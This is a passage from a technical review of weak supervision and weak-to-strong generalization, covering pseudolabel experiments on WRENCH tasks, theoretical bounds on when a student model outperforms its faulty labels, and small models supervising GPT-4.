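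Merging matters more when the merged label is the final product. *SALUS* (2026) describes a system that finds wrong answers in benchmarks pairing questions with database queries, using a label model's probabilities to score whether each answer is correct. Its labelling functions draw on three kinds of evidence: the results of running the query, the query's structure, and whether the query matches the question. On 298 hand-checked tasks, functions using different kinds of evidence had an average correlation of only 0.081. This is consistent with independent errors, but also with functions that are only a little better than guessing.

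### The true labels behind the results

The weakly supervised students in WRENCH did not train on any true labels, but Zhang and colleagues used a validation set, labelled examples held back from training, to choose settings such as the learning rate and to decide when to stop training. For film reviews, the validation set contained 2,500 true labels.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested how much the true labels used for validation contributed. They trained RoBERTa on pseudolabels for eight WRENCH datasets, using five methods, including COSINE. When they chose settings with true labels, every method beat the pseudolabels it had trained on. This advantage almost disappeared when they validated on pseudolabels instead, and the chosen settings were no better than random ones. Five true labels per class were usually enough to restore the advantage, and the benefit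 levelled off at around 30 per class.

Anyone who has those labels could also train on them, so Zhu and colleagues compared training on them with using them for validation. On film reviews, training directly on ten true labels per class, or 20 in total, beat COSINE, which had the same 20 labels for validation and 20,000 pseudolabelled reviews. Direct training also won with ten labels per class on restaurant and business reviews and on question types, and with 20 per class on news topics. To win at identifying relations between entities, it needed 10 to 20 per class. For finding names in text, it needed 50 labelled sentences on one dataset and 400 on a harder one.

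The fairest comparison lets weak supervision train on the true labels too, after it has trained on the pseudolabels. Zhu and colleagues' accuracies for three of the tasks were:

| Task | True labels per class | True labels only | Pseudolabels, with true labels for validation | Pseudolabels, then true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 70.5% | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| Film reviews | 50 | 88.0% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
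| Question types | 5 | 63% | 64% | 84% |
| Question types | 50 | 93% | 68% | 94% |
| Chemical–protein relations | 5 | 42% | 51% | 59% |
| Chemical–protein relations | 50 | 72% | 55% | 73% |

Pseudolabels clearly help when there are five true labels per class. In classifying questions by type, training on both pseudolabels and true labels scored about 20 points higher than training on either alone. With 50 true labels per class (or 500 labeled sentences for finding names), pseudolabels added less than 1 point on six of the eight datasets. Training on true labels after pseudolabels also removed most of the difference between training methods, and plain training on pseudolabels then did as well as COSINE.

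Zhu and colleagues conclude that weak supervision needs much improvement before it helps in realistic projects with few labels. They add that writing rules also takes someone who knows the subject and can program. Their evidence is strongest for tasks like these eight, which are in English, mostly have few classes and suit a good pretrained model. They did not test pseudolabels from large language models.

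### How many hand labels is weak supervision worth?

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced these results and argued that the tasks were too easy. They measured the value of weak supervision by a crossover point. One model trains only on hand labels, while another trains on pseudolabels first and then on the same hand labels. The crossover is the number of hand labels at which the first model catches up. It came before 200 labels on four of six older WRENCH tasks. Tasks with more classes or more specialised content gave higher figures:

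| Task | Classes | Hand labels needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations, original rules | 10 | About 800 |
| Chemical–protein relations, improved rules | 10 | About 1,600 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 18 | Between 500 and 1,000 |
| Amazon reviews by product category | 31 | More than 1,000 |
| Questions from bank customers | 77 | More than the 1,000 available |
| Unfair clauses in terms of service | 9 | More than the 200 available |

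The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because one counts labels per class and the other counts them in total. For example, 1,000 labels across 77 kinds of banking question is only about 13 per class. A crossover can also be high even when weak supervision's lead is small. With about 1,450 hand labels, its lead on Amazon reviews was 0.7 points.

The contract task provides stronger evidence. More than 90% of its sentences belong to one class, so a random sample of 200 labels includes fewer than about 20 examples from all the other classes combined. With all 200 labels, weak supervision scored 0.58 on an F1 measure that weights classes equally, while hand labels alone scored 0.35. A law student wrote the rules, and rules can describe rare kinds of clauses that barely appear in a small random sample. Rules can also transfer to new tasks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues translated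 Chinese and Japanese requests into English, applied only the existing English rules, and obtained crossovers above 1,000.

These crossover figures also leave out the labelled examples that the rule writers looked at while they worked, 250 of them for the banking task. With 250 further hand labels, weak supervision reached 75.2% on the banking questions, the same as a model trained on 500 hand labels alone. If the 250 examples behind the rules are counted, weak supervision has no advantage at that point. A practical user could recover some of the advantage by training on those examples too.

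On the chemical–protein task in the same study, improving the rules had much more effect than changing the label model. The researchers consulted a neuroscience PhD student, replaced some keywords and made several rules account for the distance between the two names in the text. Accuracy on covered examples rose from 55% to 63%, while coverage fell from 86% to 81%. This roughly doubled the crossover as measured by F1, although the student model's accuracy improved less. With the improved rules and 100 hand labels, student models trained with four different label models scored between 60.6% and 62.5%, and majority voting did best. Hand labels alone gave 50.4%. A poor choice of label model can still cancel the benefit of good rules. On the contract task, FlyingSquid reduced the score from 0.58 to 0.35, no better than using no rules at all.

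### What the student already knows

If RoBERTa needs only 20 labelled film reviews to beat a system with 20,000 pseudolabels, it must have learned most of the distinction between praise and hostility in pretraining, and the labels elicit that knowledge in the ordinary sense. Zhu and colleagues mention an even more extreme case, in which a prompting method classified news topics with 85.9% accuracy from four labelled examples in total. A high crossover suggests that the student has more left to learn, but it may also just reflect the number of classes or how rare some of them are.

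Zhu and colleagues tested the role of pretraining by taking three versions of RoBERTa, pretrained on 1 million, 10 million and 100 billion words, and training them on the same pseudolabels. With little pretraining, the student fitted the errors in the pseudolabels faster than it learned the true labels, and it struggled to beat the pseudolabels at any stage. The fully pretrained student agreed with the true labels more than with the pseudolabels early in training, even though it was trained only on the pseudolabels. WRENCH's tasks of marking names and other terms in text show a similar contrast. Majority votes scored 64.4 on average. A network trained from scratch on those votes scored 62.5, while the pretrained model BERT, trained on the same votes, scored 65.6. The best label model on these tasks scored 66.3 without a student, and it was the only label model that used BERT's representation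 of the text as well as the votes.

The fully pretrained student's advantage was temporary. As training continued, its predictions moved towards the pseudolabels, including the wrong ones, so the experimenters used true labels to choose when to stop. This matters for elicitation because nobody has a validation set for questions that people can't answer. An experiment that withholds true labels from training, but uses them to choose the stopping point or the learning rate, will overestimate what the method could achieve on such questions. Five labels per class made most of the difference between a student that beat its pseudolabels and one that didn't, so using even a few true labels this way can determine the result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that knowing the proportion of wrong pseudolabels might be enough to choose some settings without a validation set, but that proportion is also unknown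 for questions beyond the supervisors' ability.

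## Why can a model trained on faulty labels become more accurate than the labels?

A model can become more accurate than the labels it was trained on when the labels' mistakes are harder to learn than the truth. This happens if the mistakes conflict with correct labels on similar examples, or if they depend on something that the model's representation of the text omits or barely captures. If the model can easily represent the mistakes, it will usually repeat them.

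### Why a rule's errors are not random noise

Training pushes a student to match its pseudolabels, whether or not they are right. A student flexible enough to match them perfectly should reproduce every mistake, and training doesn't constrain its answers on examples that have no pseudolabel. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with two rules for labeling film reviews, that "incredible" means positive and "horrible" means negative. A bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word in a review, can fit these labels perfectly by learning only the two rules, with a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word.

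If the errors were random, it would be easy to explain how the student becomes more accurate than its labels. If someone flipped a random 20% of correct labels, about four in five reviews with similar wording would still have the right label, and the student couldn't tell from the text which labels had changed. Its best prediction for all of these reviews would be the right label. But a rule's mistakes are deterministic, even though some theories of weak supervision treat pseudolabels as randomly noisy. The rule always gives a positive label to a review that calls a film "an incredible burden", and a student can predict this mistake from the word "incredible".

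Earlier guarantees for weak supervision don't explain the improvement either. Fu and colleagues, in the paper that introduced FlyingSquid, bound the student's error using the gap between the label model's probabilities and the truth. Lang and colleagues work out this bound for a single rule that mislabels a share a of the examples it covers, equally often in two balanced classes. The best possible label model gives each of the rule's labels a probability of 1 − a. When a label is right, the true probabilities are 1 and 0 while the label model's are 1 − a and a, so the differences add up to 2a. When a label is wrong, they add up to 2(1 − a). The average over all covered examples is

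(1 − a) × 2a + a × 2(1 − a) = 4a(1 − a)

This bound exceeds a, the error rate of the labels, whenever a is below 3/4. For a rule that is wrong 20% of the time, the student's error rate can be as high as 64% under the bound. The bound also counts every uncovered example as an error, although random guessing would get half of them right.

Ratner and colleagues' guarantee for data programming assumes that, given the pseudolabel, the text contains no further information about the true label. If that were true, there would be no reason to train a student on the text.

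### Mislabelled examples with correctly labelled neighbours

A rule's mistakes can look random to a student that sees different evidence. Suppose the rule reads only a review's title and the student reads only its body, and that within each class the title and the body are independent. Let e be the student's error rate and d the rate at which it disagrees with the pseudolabels. With two classes, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so

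d = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)a, which gives e = (d − a)/(1 − 2a)

If the rule is wrong on 20% of reviews and the student disagrees with it on 23%, the student is wrong on only 0.03/0.6 = 5%. The student's disagreement can't fall below 20%, and at that minimum it makes no errors, so the student becomes most accurate by fitting the faulty labels as closely as possible. Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proved a result of this kind in 1998 for a method called co-training.

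Most students can see the words that the rule checks, so this independence rarely holds. Lang and colleagues replace it with a weaker condition on similar examples, which they call neighbours. A review's neighbours might be its paraphrases. The rule mislabels "Watching it was an incredible burden" but correctly labels its paraphrase "Watching it was a horrible burden". A student is robust at a review if it gives the review and its neighbours the same label. If a student is robust at the first review and labels the paraphrase correctly, it also labels the first review correctly, which contradicts that review's pseudolabel.

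Expansion means there are enough of these pairs. The correctly labelled reviews expand to the mislabelled ones by a factor c if every set containing a share p of the correctly labelled reviews has neighbours that make up at least c × p of the mislabelled ones. With c = 0.8, a student that is robustly right on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews must be right on at least 72% of the mislabelled ones. The condition applies only to sets that have at least a minimum size q and that could arise from a possible student's answers, so it depends on the kind of student as well as on the data.

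To see how this limits the student's error, take the covered reviews of one true class, and let u be the share of mislabelled reviews that the student gets right. Its disagreements with the pseudolabels include these corrections, a × u of all the reviews, which are not errors. They leave out the mislabelled reviews on which it repeats the rule's mistake, a × (1 − u), which are errors. So

student's error = d − au + a(1 − u) = d + a(1 − 2u)

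Expansion guarantees that u is at least c times the share of correctly labelled reviews on which the student is robustly right. If the student fits the pseudolabels closely enough for that share to be at least three quarters, u is at least 0.75c. The theorem on pseudolabel correction adds a penalty for r, the share of reviews at which the student is not robust:

student's error ≤ d + a(1 − 1.5c) + r × 2a/(1 − 2a)

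Without expansion, c is 0 and the first two terms are d + a, which limits the error of any classifier. Enough expansion can bring the bound below a, in which case the student must be more accurate than its labels.

The theorem on coverage expansion uses similar reasoning. Let e now be the student's error rate on the uncovered reviews of one class. If these reviews expand to the correctly labelled ones, a robust student that is wrong on a share e of them must also be wrong on at least c × e of the correctly labelled ones, where every error is a disagreement with the pseudolabels. If they also expand to the mislabelled reviews, the student's right answers on uncovered reviews force it to be right on some mislabelled ones, which causes more disagreements. Adding these up gives d ≥ ce(1 − a) + c(1 − e)a, or

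e ≤ (d − ca)/(c(1 − 2a))

The full theorem again adds a penalty for imperfect robustness, and its main term can't fall below q. So a student that fits the pseudolabels well can't be wrong on too many uncovered reviews, even though it never trained on them. With c = 1 and perfect robustness, this becomes the co-training formula.

Earlier proofs of this type required students to give most examples the same label as all their neighbours, which trained networks seldom do. Lang and colleagues allow some disagreement. For instance, if a student gives a review and a random neighbour different labels 2% of the time, then at most 20% of reviews can have more than 10% of their neighbours labelled differently. But their proof needs a stronger form of expansion that doesn't depend on a few rare links between examples.

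### A test with two words

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on 25,000 IMDb training reviews. Their rule counted the words "incredible" and "horrible", labeled each review with the class whose word appeared more often, and left the rest unlabeled. It labeled only 6% of the reviews, about 1,500. The student was a linear classifier whose input came from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors. They trained the classifier five times on random subsets of the labeled reviews, and didn't use true labels to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

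| Reviews | Rule's error | Bound on the student's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, covered | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive, covered | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Negative, uncovered | no labels | 37% | 16% |
| Positive, uncovered | no labels | 33% | 29% |

On negative reviews, the student corrected most of the rule's mistakes, as the bound predicted. On positive reviews, the bound was higher than the rule's error, so it didn't guarantee an improvement, and the student was slightly less accurate than the rule in the worst run. Judging by the formula for the student's error, the student seems to have corrected about 40% of the wrong labels in that run and overturned nearly a quarter of the right ones. Averaged over the five runs, the student was 2 points more accurate than the rule, a difference well within the variation between runs.

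The student averaged 81.8% accuracy across all the test reviews, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels. Most of its correct predictions were coverage expansion, since the rule abstained on 94% of reviews.

A bag-of-words student trained on the same pseudolabels learned only the rule. It matched the rule's accuracy on covered reviews and classified every uncovered review as negative, which gave it 50.1% accuracy overall. Bag-of-words reached 84.9% when trained on true labels, so word counts contain enough information to classify most reviews correctly. The student trained on pseudolabels used only the rule's two words because they were enough to fit those labels. It isn't robust in the sense the theorems require, because replacing "incredible" with "horrible" reverses its prediction.

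The bounds in the table are less certain than they look. Checking every possible set for expansion is computationally intractable, so the researchers measured it only on the sets produced by their five trained students, and another student might produce a set that expands less. To find neighbours, they had a language model paraphrase a review without the rule's word, had GPT-4 add the opposite word to the paraphrase, and used a classifier trained on true labels to check that the sentiment stayed the same. They also left out the penalty for non-robust reviews. With that penalty, the first bound would stay below the rule's 11% only if the student were robust on at least about three quarters of the covered negative reviews.

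The bound for uncovered negative reviews is especially fragile. These reviews expanded to correctly labelled ones by a factor of only 0.16, so one more percentage point of disagreement with the pseudolabels would raise the bound by roughly 30 points. The experiment does show that expansion can exist in real text, and the class with more expansion also had more correction. But it used one crude rule and a linear student, which is far from fine-tuning all of a large language model. The method also needs a supervisor that is right more often than wrong in each class.

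### Learning a hard pattern from examples that also contain an easy one

Expansion is an abstract condition that doesn't identify which examples to collect. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) give a more concrete account, which assumes that each example can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. In the first section's film-review example, the word "boring" is an easy pattern and looking at the clock is a hard one. A review with both is an overlap point. The keyword rule labels such reviews correctly, so the student learns the hard pattern from them.

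Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both patterns. If 1% of 20,000 reviews contain both, the student effectively has 200 examples from which to learn the hard pattern, because the rest contain only the easy pattern or have unreliable labels. Shin and colleagues use Lang and colleagues' framework to derive a bound in which correctly labelled overlap points expand to mislabelled hard-only points. The bound has the same form as d + a(1 − 2u), but u is now the share of mislabelled hard-only examples that the student corrects.

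One simulation used a fixed set of 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples and gradually added overlap points. The student's gain over its supervisor came mainly on hard-only examples. With few overlap points, the student did worse than its supervisor on easy-only examples, because the bad labels on hard-only examples interfered with what it learned about the easy pattern. So adding examples that the supervisor can't label accurately may make the student less accurate unless enough overlap points are added too.

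Nobody knows which patterns each example in a real dataset contains, so Shin and colleagues estimated them. They counted an example as hard-only if the weak model had low confidence in its label, and as an overlap point if the weak model was confident but the example's representation resembled that of a hard-only example. They then varied the estimated share of overlap points from 0% to 100% in training sets for language models and for nine WRENCH tasks, where Snorkel's label model supplied the pseudolabels. The student generally improved as this share rose, but on some datasets it did not beat its supervisor because there were too few overlap points or the estimates were too noisy. Raising the share also removes hard-only examples, which have the least reliable labels, so part of the improvement may have come from cleaner labels.

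The bag-of-words experiment shows that overlap alone isn't sufficient. Many reviews containing "horrible" must also contain other negative words, and a bag-of-words student can use those words when it has true labels. When trained on pseudolabels, it learned only the easy pattern, because that was enough to fit them. The theorem excludes such students by requiring robustness, which the intuitive account leaves out. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks probably have many levels of difficulty, not just two.

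### Mistakes that the student cannot represent

The theory so far depends on relationships between examples. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) instead explains the improvement by what the student can represent. It studies models that predict a number, such as a film's rating, and measures error as the average squared difference from the truth. The student has a fixed representation from pretraining and learns a simple, typically linear, function of it.

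Suppose a supervisor's ratings are 2 points too high or too low depending on whether a review has an odd number of words, and another 1 point either way depending on whether it is long or short. If these two errors are unrelated, the supervisor's average squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. A student whose representation includes length but not whether the word count is odd can copy only the length error, so after training its average squared error is 1. Its misfit, the average squared difference between its predictions and the supervisor's labels, is 4. The student's gain over the supervisor is 5 − 1 = 4, the same as its misfit.

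The theorem says that, in general,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The proof treats each set of predictions as a point in space, with average squared difference as squared distance. The functions the student can learn form a region that contains the truth, while the supervisor's predictions may lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. If the region is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in it is also in it, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the supervisor to the student plus that from the student to the truth. For linear functions the angle is exactly 90°, so the gain equals the misfit.

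The region is convex if only a network's last linear layer is trained, but generally not if all its layers are. The theorem also assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly and has unlimited pseudolabelled data. A second version relaxes these two assumptions and adds error terms. One of these shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

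Simulations matched the theory closely. Charikar and colleagues also used small transformers to supervise MolBERT, a larger model pretrained on molecules, in predicting chemical properties. The gain again tracked the misfit, but not exactly. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fats, the student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit for all eight supervisors. The actual errors were between 1.07 and 1.24, so the extra terms matter in practice.

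A large misfit may also mean that the student has failed to learn something true. Charikar and colleagues demonstrated this by swapping the two models' roles, so that the supervisor's labels were nearly correct and the student had the worse representation. The misfit then measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same reversal occurred without a swap with little pretraining data, because the smaller network learned the better representation. Someone without true labels can measure the misfit but can't tell from it whether the student has discarded the supervisor's errors or its knowledge.

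*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, the loss normally used to train language models. It also replaces the convexity assumption with students that average the outputs of k models. This adds an error term that vanishes as k grows, but the term may be large for ordinary fine-tuning, which produces only one model.

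### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

The misfit theorem gives less reason to expect improvement when the student is very capable. If the student in the ratings example could also represent whether the word count is odd, it would fit the supervisor's labels perfectly and gain nothing. A large pretrained model may represent most of what a supervisor's mistakes depend on. Such a model can still be more accurate than its labels for part of training if it represents the truth more prominently than the mistakes.

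For example, a linear student trained by gradient descent on uncorrelated features learns each feature at a rate proportional to its variance. Suppose the features that determine the true rating and the feature for length each have a variance of 1, while the feature for odd word counts has a variance of 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes 10% of the remaining gap for the high-variance features and 0.1% for the low-variance one. After 50 steps, the student has learned 99.5% of the true rating and of the length error, but only 5% of the error from odd word counts, so its squared error is about 1. After 5,000 steps, it has learned more than 99% of the error from odd word counts too, and its squared error has risen to almost 5.

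This matches the gradual drift towards the pseudolabels that Zhu and colleagues saw in RoBERTa. The calculation may also explain why they could not tell when to stop training from pseudolabels alone. A rule makes the same kinds of mistakes on held-out examples as on training examples, so a student that learns those mistakes scores better on held-out pseudolabels. Lang and colleagues used held-out pseudolabels to decide when to stop training, and their student still beat the rule on negative reviews. But their linear classifier could not fit the rule exactly with SentenceBERT's vectors, so training too long would have harmed it less.

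Early stopping helps only when the truth is more salient than the mistakes. If the variances in the example were reversed, the student would learn the error from odd word counts first, and stopping early would preserve it. Spurious correlations can create this situation in real data (see the later section).

### Bringing out a feature from pretraining

These explanations mostly treat the student's representation as fixed, but fine-tuning a whole language model changes it. Burns and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning makes concepts from pretraining more salient. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this claim for a simplified reward model, a network that scores responses.

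In this setting, each prompt and response is a vector of d random numbers, and the true reward is a sum of terms for different tasks. Each term depends only on the input's component along one direction, the feature for that task. The strong model's pretraining has narrowed each feature down to a smaller space of s dimensions but hasn't identified the exact direction within it. The weak model has learned the direction for one task almost exactly, and it provides the training signal for that task.

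By the theorem, a substantial fraction of the strong model's neurons for that task align with the right direction after about s^1.5 training steps, each with one new example. Apart from logarithmic factors, this number doesn't depend on d. The weak model's own training needs about d^(p/2) × s^((p−2)/2) examples, where p is a number above 2 that measures how hard the feature is to detect. With d = 10,000, s = 100 and p = 4, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the strong model needs about 1,000 examples and the weak model 10 billion. The strong model learns so much faster mainly because nearly all its training inputs lie in the small space that pretraining identified. The theorem is a precise version of the idea that weak labels can select something a model has largely learned instead of teaching it from scratch.

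However, the theorem doesn't show that the strong model becomes more accurate than the weak model on the target task. It guarantees alignment only to within an error about as large as the weak model's, and it requires the weak model's error to be at most about 1/√s, or 10% when s = 100. The strong model's advantage is that it learns the target feature quickly while keeping its features for other tasks.

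Awano and Suzuki prove separately that these other features survive until training ends if they overlap little with the target task's space and have enough neurons. They offer this as a justification for early stopping, but the proof concerns forgetting other tasks, whereas Zhu and colleagues' students came to copy errors on the task they were learning. For the copying of errors, Awano and Suzuki cite a 2025 analysis by Medvedev and colleagues, which covers models whose representations stay fixed.

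The paper also proves that standard fine-tuning on correct labels can erase features similar to the target. But this fine-tuning also uses different training inputs, which are random vectors in all d dimensions instead of vectors from the small space around the target task, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

The model in these proofs is much simpler than a language model. It has two layers, its inputs follow a normal distribution, and its neurons are already sorted by task when fine-tuning begins. Awano and Suzuki cite evidence that real language models also store concepts in small subspaces and concentrate tasks in particular neurons, but their own experiments use only synthetic data.

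## How much of a strong language model's ability do weak labels recover?

Weak labels have recovered from about a tenth to nearly all of the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels, depending on the task and the training method. The highest figures come from studies that also used some true labels, either to learn which weak labels to trust or to choose between methods. Some of the measured recovery needed no weak labels, because the strong model was already more accurate than its supervisor before any fine-tuning.

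### Small models supervising GPT-4

Burns and colleagues began this line of research in 2023 with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They fine-tuned each small supervisor on true labels before it labelled examples for a larger student. The tasks were 22 language datasets recast as two-way choices, chess puzzles in which the model must find the best first move, and reward modelling, which means predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. Students trained in the ordinary way almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins:

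| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it most |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A loss that rewards confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | A chain of intermediate supervisors |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra language-model training on the responses |

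Of these tasks, reward modelling is closest to the problem the experiments simulate, because developers use reward models to pass human judgments on to chatbots. Weak labels also recovered the least of the strong model's ability on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people. They did not settle why weak labels recovered so much more on the language datasets.

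On chess, a larger student recovered a smaller share of the gap from the same supervisor. Training in steps helped, with the smallest model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled them for the next. This made little difference on the language datasets and none on reward modelling. Training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred, did help on reward modelling. It raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. However, some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student help that a weak supervisor couldn't.

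### Letting the student disagree with its labels

The largest improvement came from the confidence loss, which reinforces the student's predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiments with open models, explains that the simplest form of this loss is equivalent to replacing each weak label with a weighted average of that label and the student's current prediction, after rounding the prediction to 0% or 100%.

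Suppose the weak supervisor gives a film review a 30% chance of being positive and the student gives it 60%, which rounds to 100%. With equal weights, the new label is (30 + 100)/2 = 65%. Training on it moves the student up from 60%, whereas training on the weak label alone would move it down towards 30%. Even a weak label of 0% would give a new label of 50%, so with these weights no weak label can by itself reverse the student's prediction for that review, though what the student learns from other reviews still can.

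This is useful only if the student's predictions are mostly right, which may explain why the results depended on the student's size. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

A student could also reduce this loss by confidently giving every review the same label. EleutherAI guarded against this by rounding up only predictions above the median of the last 32, so about half always count as positive. This works for these datasets, which Burns and colleagues had roughly balanced, but the method relies on knowing the class balance, as some label models do.

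In EleutherAI's experiments, a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion on 25 datasets. The student beat its supervisor on all but four, where every model was almost perfect. The confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of the other 21, but the average gain wasn't statistically significant. Training a new student on the first student's predictions didn't consistently help, and neither did discarding the weak labels that disagreed most with a probe of the student's activations.

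EleutherAI notes that its models are in the size range where Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit from the confidence loss. It suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, the rest of the gap comes from what the student learns from true labels. Later results on other tasks, described below, make this doubtful as a general rule.

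### How much the student copies its supervisor

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that made no errors would agree with it on exactly 70% of examples. If they agree on more than 70%, the student is repeating some of the supervisor's errors. With ordinary training, agreement on every task was often well above the supervisor's accuracy.

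Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. The misfit theorem might lead one to expect the opposite, since it implies that a student able to represent every error would gain nothing. The larger students may have had enough capacity to fit the errors but too little training to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data are limited. Human errors could be easier to copy, since language models are trained on so much human writing.

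The students drifted towards the weak labels' errors as training went on. When the two models were far apart in size, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language datasets, choosing the best stopping point with true labels gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end, and about 0.10 higher than choosing it with weak labels. Burns and colleagues call using true labels this way "cheating" and leave it out of their main results. The confidence loss made the choice of stopping point matter less.

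### Telling elicitation from teaching

Neither PGR nor the student's performance before training shows whether the labels brought out an ability or taught it. A model may perform at chance before training because it lacks the ability, or because the prompt doesn't specify which ability to use. To distinguish the two, we need to know how much the training had to add.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines one measure of how much information a model takes from its labels. Suppose a model predicts the labels of 1,000 film reviews one at a time and trains on each label after predicting it. The loss on each prediction is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual label, so the loss is 1 bit if p is 50% and 0.07 bits if p is 95%. The excess description length is the total loss minus the final model's total loss on the same labels.

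Two models could both start by guessing and end up giving 95% probability to the right label. If the first gets there after 20 reviews and the second after 500, their excesses are about 19 bits and 463 bits. Their accuracy is the same before and after training, but the second model learned far more from the labels. Random labels give an excess near zero because they contain nothing general to learn. The excess is harder to interpret for weak labels, since a model can also learn the supervisor's predictable mistakes, and the measure would count those along with the truth.

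Another approach restricts how much of the model can change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test that updates only a random fraction of the parameters, usually for 100 steps, and divides the model's score by its score when all of them are updated. If a model scores 60% after updating 1% of its parameters and 80% after updating all of them, the ratio is 0.75. Some behaviours are easy for any model to learn, so the test compares this ratio with that of similar models believed to lack the behaviour. A high ratio is evidence that the model already had the behaviour only if the comparison models have lower ratios.

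Researchers can also keep the task fixed and vary the pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to beat their weak supervisors. The ability to beat them appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining continued, and it correlated with how well a linear boundary could separate the relevant concepts in the model's activations. This fits the idea that weak labels elicit what a model learned in pretraining, because the labels were not enough until the model had been pretrained for long enough. It doesn't prove that the model had fully learned the concept before it saw the weak labels, since better pretraining also makes new things easier to learn.

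Yao and colleagues also prove a simplified version of this result, in which learning means finding one direction in a high-dimensional space. A student that starts from a random direction makes almost no progress with the amount of data they allow, even if every label is correct. A student that pretraining has placed close enough to the right direction improves on weak labels until the supervisor's bias stops it from getting any closer. The proof guarantees this only if the student starts within a certain angle of the right direction, between 0.6° and 6.1° depending on the model, although in simulations it worked from as far away as about 50°. So in this simplified setting the weak labels help the student find the direction, and the difference between elicitation and teaching is one of degree.

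Burns and colleagues report evidence for the same conclusion. On seven of their language tasks, they put five correctly labelled examples into the prompt without changing the model. The largest models often performed nearly as well this way as they did after fine-tuning on true labels. Five examples can hardly teach a model common-sense reasoning, so the ceiling model must have had most of its ability on such tasks before fine-tuning.

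They also compared linear probes of the student's final activations. A probe trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on true labels. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on true labels, accuracy rose to 78%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the true answer easier to read from the activations, closing 60% of the gap between the first probe and full fine-tuning. The second probe was also clearly more accurate than the answers of the model fine-tuned on weak labels, so the model's activations held more information about the true answer than its outputs did, though finding the right direction for the probe required true labels.

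Many of these tasks probably resemble text that the models saw in pretraining, which would make the relevant abilities unusually easy to elicit. As a check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for students built on DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The students did much better than AlexNet, so the effect doesn't require having seen people perform the task. But their advantage was in recognizing images, and the task didn't require them to reveal facts that people could not check.

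### Deciding which weak labels to trust

One can also choose which labels the student learns from, rather than change how it learns. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak supervisor's answer is correct, using the supervisor's internal activations as it finishes answering. They trained this network on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers, then applied it to five other multiple-choice benchmarks. They kept the answers it rated most likely to be correct and trained the student on those.

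In weak-supervision terms, the network makes the supervisor abstain when it is likely to be wrong, which gives up coverage for accuracy. One supervisor scored 52.6% on these benchmarks, but 98% of the answers the network kept from it were right. The student then has few errors to correct, and its task is mostly coverage expansion.

The most striking result is for a student with 13 billion parameters whose supervisor, with 1 billion, scored 43.1%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score, not from the supervisor's, so their figures are not PGRs. The last column of the table gives the PGRs that follow from the same accuracies:

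| What the student trained on | Accuracy | Recovery from the untrained student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 0.83 |
| Labels the supervisor was most confident in | 75.1% | 18% | 0.84 |
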